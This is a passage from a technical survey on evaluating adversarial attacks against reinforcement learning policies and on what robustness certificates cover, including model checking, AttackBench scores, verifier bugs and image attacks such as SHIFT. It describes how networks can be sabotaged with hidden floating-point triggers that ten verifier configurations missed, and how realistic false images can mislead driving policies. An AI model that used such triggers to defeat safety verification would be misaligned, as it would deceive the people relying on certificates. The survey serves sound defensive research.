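A model checker is a program that calculates exact probabilities for a system with finitely many states and known rules. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses one to evaluate attacks. Once the policy and the attack are fixed, each state leads to the next with known probabilities, so the checker can calculate the chance of a failure such as a collision within 100 steps. The result has no sampling error, even if the environment is random.

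To find the worst case, they allowed noise on one feature of the observation and listed every action the noise could cause in each state. The checker then chose the most harmful of these actions in each state. This resembles the tree of actions in the exact search, but it handles chance events and returns a probability of failure instead of the minimum noise.

Gross and colleagues tested two attacks on several small tasks. Both use a single gradient step, but the targeted attack alters one chosen feature while the broad attack alters the whole observation. The table shows how much each attack raised the probability of failure.

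| Failure | Feature and largest change | Worst case for that feature | Targeted attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | Fuel level, 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel | Vertical position, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi never finishes its second job | "Done" signal, 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
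| Collision | Obstacle's position, 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout | Non-renewable power, 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

In the first row, an attacker can make the failure certain, but someone who ran only the broad attack would have called the policy safe, and someone who ran only the targeted attack would have estimated a 25% risk. In the second row, both attacks are optimal.

In the last two rows, an attack seems to beat the worst case because the broad attack can change every feature, while the worst case is for changes to only one. The same kind of mismatch produces an optimality gap below 1. This result doesn't show that the broad attack is optimal, because the worst case for changes to every feature could be even higher.

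Computing the worst case for the collision task took 65 seconds, while evaluating either attack took more than 200. Memory is the limit, because the checker has to store every state that any allowed noise could produce, while evaluating one fixed attack requires only the states that attack reaches. Gross and colleagues therefore recommend the targeted attack for larger models.

The features and noise caps in these tasks are whole numbers, so a tester could repeat the calculation with caps of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first one where the probability of failure exceeds an acceptable level. That would give an exact minimum for a random environment, which the tree search of Krish and colleagues can't provide.

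### Using the best of many attacks

When the exact minimum is not available, the smallest successful noise found by a large collection of attacks can be used instead. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and recorded the smallest successful noise for each image. Together, these records describe a hypothetical attack that matches the best tested attack on every image.

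To score a real attack, they plot the network's accuracy against the noise cap and measure the area under the curve. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner and leaves a smaller area. The score, called local optimality, is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy without noise, A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the imaginary best attack, and ε₀ is the cap at which the best attack fools the network on every image. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that always matches the best scores 1, and one that never succeeds below ε₀ scores 0. Averaging over several networks gives the attack's global optimality.

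Suppose a network classifies three images correctly without noise. The smallest noise known to cause failure is 1%, 2% and 3%, and the attack being judged needs 1%, 3% and 30%. Then ε₀ is 3%, A* is 2 and A is 2.33, so the attack scores 0.67. It would score the same if it needed only 3% for the last image, because the curve stops at ε₀. The optimality gaps, calculated from the best known noise, are 1, 1.5 and 10, and they show the large overestimate on the third image that the score misses. The score is convenient for ranking attacks across many networks, but it is a poor guide to how much an attack overestimates the noise needed.

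No attack scored 100%. On the CIFAR-10 image networks, the best scored 97.6% for L-infinity noise, 93.2% for L1 and 92.9% for L2. Even the best attacks therefore missed smaller noise that another attack on the list found.

The differences between versions of the same attack were much larger. An L1 attack called APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in a popular software library. The library version restarted from five random points instead of one, and used up its allowance of 2,000 network calls before it tried the smaller noise levels. On ImageNet with L-infinity noise, the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97% for another library's version that used a different loss function. The software can therefore cause a large gap between an attack and the minimum, so the results of the two weaker attacks on Cart Pole call for caution.

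The smallest noise found by many attacks is still only an upper bound on the true minimum, so every real optimality gap is at least as large as the measured one. Attacks that all follow gradients may fail in the same way, for example by getting stuck in local optima, as the attack on handwritten digits did. Adding a new attack that finds smaller noise can also lower the scores of the old ones, whereas a certified minimum never changes.

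Reinforcement learning researchers use the same approach to measure reward under a fixed noise cap. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports the worst result from six attacks, and no single attack produces it every time. For ordinarily trained policies, the learned adversary did the most harm on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD did the most on Walker2d and Ant. Sun and colleagues found the opposite order on Hopper, where their victim earned 636 under the learned adversary and 160 under PA-AD. The newer paper used the same cap but a different victim, which earned 79 and 823. Someone who chose PA-AD based on the earlier results and ran only that attack would have overestimated the second victim's reward under attack by a factor of about ten.

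Attacks that involve training also depend heavily on their settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for the learned adversary on the Walker robot. Only one brought the victim's reward below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. A tester who picked 30 combinations at random would have had a 14% chance of including the successful one. About a fifth of PA-AD's settings brought the reward below 2,000, so a random search is much more likely to find one that works.

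Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers against policies trained with one method were often ineffective against policies trained with another. A policy can therefore look robust because nobody has tuned an attack to it. They trained 2,328 attackers for each policy, where earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200. This makes them less likely to overestimate robustness, but they still can't tell how much more harm an attack could do than the strongest of the 2,328 did.

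## Checking what a certificate covers

A certified minimum means that no smaller noise causes failure in the exact case the search examined, though the verifier may be wrong. The true minimum may be lower with more steps, another start, different actions, other noisy readings or a different simulator.

### The horizon

The Cart Pole minimum of 1.6% noise applies to 15 steps. It is only an upper bound for a full episode, because an attacker with more time can tilt the pole gradually.

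Krish and colleagues give both 15 and 30 steps as the limit for Lunar Lander, so the safe reading is that no noise below 0.1% causes failure within 15 steps, and that some noise of 0.1% causes failure within 30.

Repeating the search at several lengths often shows whether the horizon is too short. Suppose the smallest noise that causes failure is 2.4% for 10 steps, 1.6% for 15 and 1.3% for 20. It is still falling, so the minimum for 100 steps is probably well below 1.3%. If it stopped falling, that would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't prove anything about longer runs.

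A proof for every horizon requires a set S of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system can't leave:

h(x, π(x + δ)) is in S for every x in S and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This condition concerns a single step, but if it holds, a system that starts in S stays in S after every step, so ε is a lower bound on ε* for any number of steps. Ladner and colleagues describe one question set that has this form without the noise. It covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each network in it combines the policy, the equations of motion and the candidate set. The hard part is finding a set that satisfies the condition, and failing to find one doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

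### The starting states

Each tree search covers a single state, whereas a real system never starts at exactly the tested one.

Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for the most fragile case, but their test on ACAS Xu shows that this method can miss it. On a uniform grid of collision states, the smallest noise that caused failure was 0.63%. Bayesian optimisation needed about 110 tree searches to get close to that value, while random sampling needed more than 200. But Bayesian optimisation didn't reach 0.63% consistently, and settled instead on the second-lowest grid value, 0.65%.

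The lowest value lay in a region where the smallest noise that causes failure changes abruptly between neighbouring states, but the statistical model assumes that it changes little. A small difference between encounters can cause such a jump. For example, the same noise might bring two aircraft to 499 feet apart in one encounter and 501 feet in a nearly identical one. Only the first counts as a collision, and causing one in the second may take much more noise.

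Here the miss amounted to only about 10 feet of error in the distance reading, but 0.63% isn't a proven minimum for the whole set either. Krish and colleagues think finding the true minimum is probably impossible when the simulator is a black box. If the equations of motion are known, it may be possible to follow whole regions of starting states at once.

### The actions

The designers of Dubins Rejoin intended it for continuous control of the rudder and throttle. To get a finite list of actions, Krish and colleagues trained a controller with four settings for each, or 16 combinations. They fed the noisy observations that had made this controller collide to the original continuous controller. The aircraft came closer to the 150-foot limit but did not collide in any trial.

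The 7.2% minimum is therefore not an upper bound for the continuous controller. It is also not a lower bound, because that controller is a different network and might fail under smaller noise.

Finer settings would probably make the two controllers behave more alike, but they would also make the tree much larger. With eight settings each for the rudder and throttle, there are 64 actions, and the largest possible tree over 15 steps grows from about 10¹⁸ paths to 10²⁷. An operator who needs the certificate could instead fly the discrete version, or use a method that follows regions of states and gives a looser bound.

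### The noise model

The smallest noise that causes failure in ACAS Xu ranges from 0.63% to above 10%, depending on which readings can be wrong. A certificate for noise in all three readings also covers noise in any one of them, but a certificate for only one reading doesn't cover noise in all three. Any reading left out of the noise model is assumed to be exact, as the velocities are in the ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander results.

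The search allows an error of the same percentage of the range in every reading, but real sensors differ in accuracy. Suppose the bearing is accurate to 1°, or 0.28% of its range, and the distance to 600 feet, or about 1%. The 0.63% certificate doesn't cover this pair because the distance error is too large, even though distance matters least. Dividing each reading by its sensor's maximum error instead of by its range fixes this. A certified minimum above 1 then means the sensors are accurate enough.

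A certificate for small noise does not cover some faults, such as delayed readings. If a distance reading arrives one second late, the drone has flown 800 feet in the meantime. In a head-on approach, the reading is then off by at least 800 feet, more than twice the 385 feet that the certificate allows. To cover this fault, the tester has to build the delay into the simulator and repeat the search.

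### Random dynamics and inaccurate simulators

In the tree, each action taken in a given state leads to exactly one next state. If the environment is random, the same pushes can topple the pole in one run and leave it standing in another. A search that fixes the random outcomes in advance certifies only those outcomes. An inaccurate simulator causes a similar problem, because a real cart with more friction than the simulated one doesn't follow the path in the proof. Comparing the simulator's predictions with recorded steps of the real system can reveal the mismatch.

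One repair handles both problems. The tester adds a disturbance d(t) to each step, limits it to a set D, and assumes the worst:

x(t+1) = h(x(t), a(t)) + d(t), with d(t) in D.

Each node of the tree then becomes a region S that contains every state the disturbances allow. The noise needed to force an action is now the smallest amount that works anywhere in the region:

c(S, a) = min over x in S of c(x, a).

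The verifier still looks for an observation x + δ that produces the action, but in a larger box. The search returns a lower bound on ε* that holds for every disturbance in D, but the regions can grow at every step until the bound is close to zero. Recorded data can show that D is too small but can't prove that it is large enough.

For systems with finitely many states, the model-checking approach of Gross and colleagues accounts for random dynamics exactly when calculating the probability of failure.

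### Policies that use past observations

Some policies use earlier observations as well as the current one, for example to judge speed from successive images. Noise in the observation at step 3 can then also affect the actions at steps 4 and 5, so the tree search can no longer choose the smallest noise at each step separately.

This can make an attack harder, because the attacker might need one error at step 3 to force the first action and a different error at step 3 to force the next. It can also make an attack easier, because an error that doesn't change the action at step 3 might make a later action easy to force. A tester who assumes the remembered observations are correct would miss the second possibility and certify too much.

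To keep the bound valid, the verifier must allow noise in every remembered observation. This gives the attacker too much freedom, because the same observation can have one error in the calculation for step 4 and another in the calculation for step 5. The result is still a lower bound on ε*, but it may be loose, and the failing sequence may not cause a failure when replayed.

An exact answer requires checking the whole path in a single query. Fixing the actions also fixes the true states, so the verifier can use one copy of the network for each step, make the copies share the same noise, and check whether any noise within the cap produces all the actions. For 15 steps, the combined network is 15 times as large as the original. The verification competition's original query format couldn't express several uses of one network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version released in 2026 was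 meant to fix this.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results for a trained network. They concluded that a verifier must account for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's.

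Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier can be right about the ideal network and wrong about the program that people run. Consider the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. Working from left to right, a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold and rounds to 2²⁴. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, it gets 1. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1 in both formats.

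Szász and colleagues hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of the additions. In one setup on a graphics processor, it classified 0.11% of digits correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, and none detected the precision trigger or the hardest of three order triggers.

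These networks were sabotaged, so the effect on an honestly trained policy should be much smaller. Rounding changes an action only when two scores are almost equal. A binary search ends at such a point, but its tolerance of 0.01% of the range is normally far larger than the rounding error of a small network. However, a hidden trigger in a policy from an untrusted supplier could make the certificate worthless.

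One remedy is to fix the number format, the hardware and the order of every addition, and make the verifier follow the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are sound under those conditions, though they didn't build such a verifier. Another remedy is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic setup, ESBMC made no mistakes but settled only 162 problems (18%). CBMC settled 371 correctly but reported nonexistent failures in another 121, and PeSCo wrongly declared 10 programs safe.

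### Bugs in the verifier

Ordinary programming errors in a verifier are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answers to the hardest verification problems. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept the 206 planted failures that strong attacks couldn't find, even after 1,000 restarts of 5,000 gradient steps each. A verifier that declares one of these cases safe must have a bug.

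Three well-known verifiers made false claims: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared a software library that gave wrong bounds for some pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown. No verifier made a false claim about the fully connected ReLU networks, which most resemble the small policies used in control.

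The 2025 verification competition included a question set of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every question in the set has a counterexample. This weakens the test, because developers know their tool should never answer "safe". Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary questions to prevent this.

They didn't test nnenum, the verifier Krish and colleagues used to compute all their minima. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 58 incorrect results for nnenum, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. That count includes missing counterexamples, so it doesn't show that nnenum declared any unsafe case safe. The 2026 entry may also differ from the version used for the minima. Still, the count is a reason to check the certified minima, because a false proof would make a minimum too high. On Cart Pole, however, none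 of the three attacks succeeded below the certified minimum.

A second verifier can check a certified minimum with much less work than it took to find. For each branch that the search left open, it runs one check, such as whether noise below 1.59% can force that action, instead of repeating the binary search. The second verifier should share as little code as possible with the first, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same error for the same reason. Checking the failing sequence only requires replaying it in the deployed software.

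### Images that change their meaning

For policies that use a camera, the choice of noise model is harder. Xiaolin Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that many defences look strong only because noise with a small norm barely changes what an image shows. In a driving simulator, pedestrians remained plainly visible after each pixel's brightness was changed by up to 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their attack, SHIFT, gives the policy a realistic image with a different meaning.

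SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in small steps. The researchers train it on normal episodes to produce the next image from the previous few images and actions. During an attack, each denoising step also steers the image towards one that makes the victim choose an action with a low expected reward in the true state. Another network, trained on normal images, keeps the result realistic.

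SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and can erase a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate scene. SHIFT-I starts from the images the victim has already received and continues a consistent false story, such as the car having already passed the crossing.

The table shows average rewards over ten runs in which every image was attacked. SA-DQN is the training method that makes it possible to certify single actions. DP-DQN and DMBP use their own diffusion models to recover the true image.

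| Policy | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Driving, SHIFT-O | Driving, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

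In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under both projected gradient descent and PA-AD, each with a cap of 15 brightness levels, and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. But the paper's claim that SHIFT cuts rewards by more than half is too broad, because SA-DQN and DMBP kept more than half of the ordinary policy's normal Freeway score under both versions of SHIFT.

Erasing a pedestrian from the image or placing a printed patch in view of the camera changes the image by more than any small L-infinity cap allows. Raising the cap far enough to allow these changes would also let the attacker redraw the rest of the scene, and hardly any useful policy could pass. An L2 certificate could cover some of these images if its radius were large enough to allow for erasing an object.

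SHIFT requires a powerful attacker who knows the true state and the victim's policy and can replace images in real time. The attack can also be detected, because a single true observation can expose the false story in SHIFT-I, and an object that suddenly vanishes can reveal SHIFT-O. An independent sensor, such as radar, may therefore be a better defence than a larger certified radius.

### Certifying control from camera images

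Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, replace the cap on pixel noise with a description of how objects move in the image. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the scene into objects, such as the cart and the pole, and describe how each one moves in the image as the state changes.
2. For a range of possible states, compute upper and lower limits for every pixel.
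3. Pass these limits through the policy to get a range of actions.
4. Combine the actions with the equations of motion to get a box that contains every possible next state, then repeat.

They tested the method on Cart Pole and two other simple tasks, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The boxes stayed useful for several steps, while earlier methods couldn't produce a useful box for even one step on Cart Pole or Acrobot, a two-part swinging arm. Computing the pixel limits for the largest images took 17 seconds for Cart Pole and 26 for Acrobot. The boxes became looser with every step, so a certificate for a full episode is still far off. The method also needs a model of the dynamics, a scene that divides neatly into objects, and simulated images that match the real camera's.

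The algorithm covers some changes that a pixel cap handles badly. As printed, it combines every action in the range with every state in the range, so it covers an image that shows the pole at one angle when it is really at another, provided both angles are in the range. It doesn't cover a missing pedestrian, because every image it uses contains all the objects. It also doesn't cover a SHIFT-I image that shows the car far from its true position, unless the range is so wide that the boxes become useless.

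Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, protect the system while it runs instead of certifying the policy in advance. At each step, a verifier takes the image that arrived and computes a box X containing every state the vehicle could be in, given a cap on the image noise and a known limit on the estimator's normal error. A filter then checks the planned action u by computing

Φ(X, u) = min over s in X and d in D of V(f(s, u, d)).

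Here f gives the next state, d is a bounded disturbance, and V is a precomputed function that is at least zero wherever some way of steering can keep the vehicle safe. If Φ is at least zero, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that maximizes Φ.

In a simulation, an aircraft used images of 8 by 16 pixels to taxi along a runway. An attack with noise of up to 0.021 per pixel drove it off the runway. With the filter, it stayed on, and each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, within the 0.1 seconds available. All 100,000 trajectories simulated from states in the initial box also stayed on the runway.

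The guarantee has no time limit and covers every starting state in the safe set. It also accounts for disturbances. Another test used an estimator that takes three successive measurements. But the guarantee holds only if the box of possible states is small enough. If the aircraft might be near either edge of the runway, no single turn is safe in both cases, so the system has to check the box as it runs. The proof also covers only one control input, and the time needed to compute V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The certificate applies to the policy and filter together, so it doesn't give ε* for the policy alone.

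GUARDIAN still assumes an L-infinity cap on the image noise. If a SHIFT image exceeds the cap, the true position may lie outside the box, and the filter may then approve an action that is safe only at the false position.
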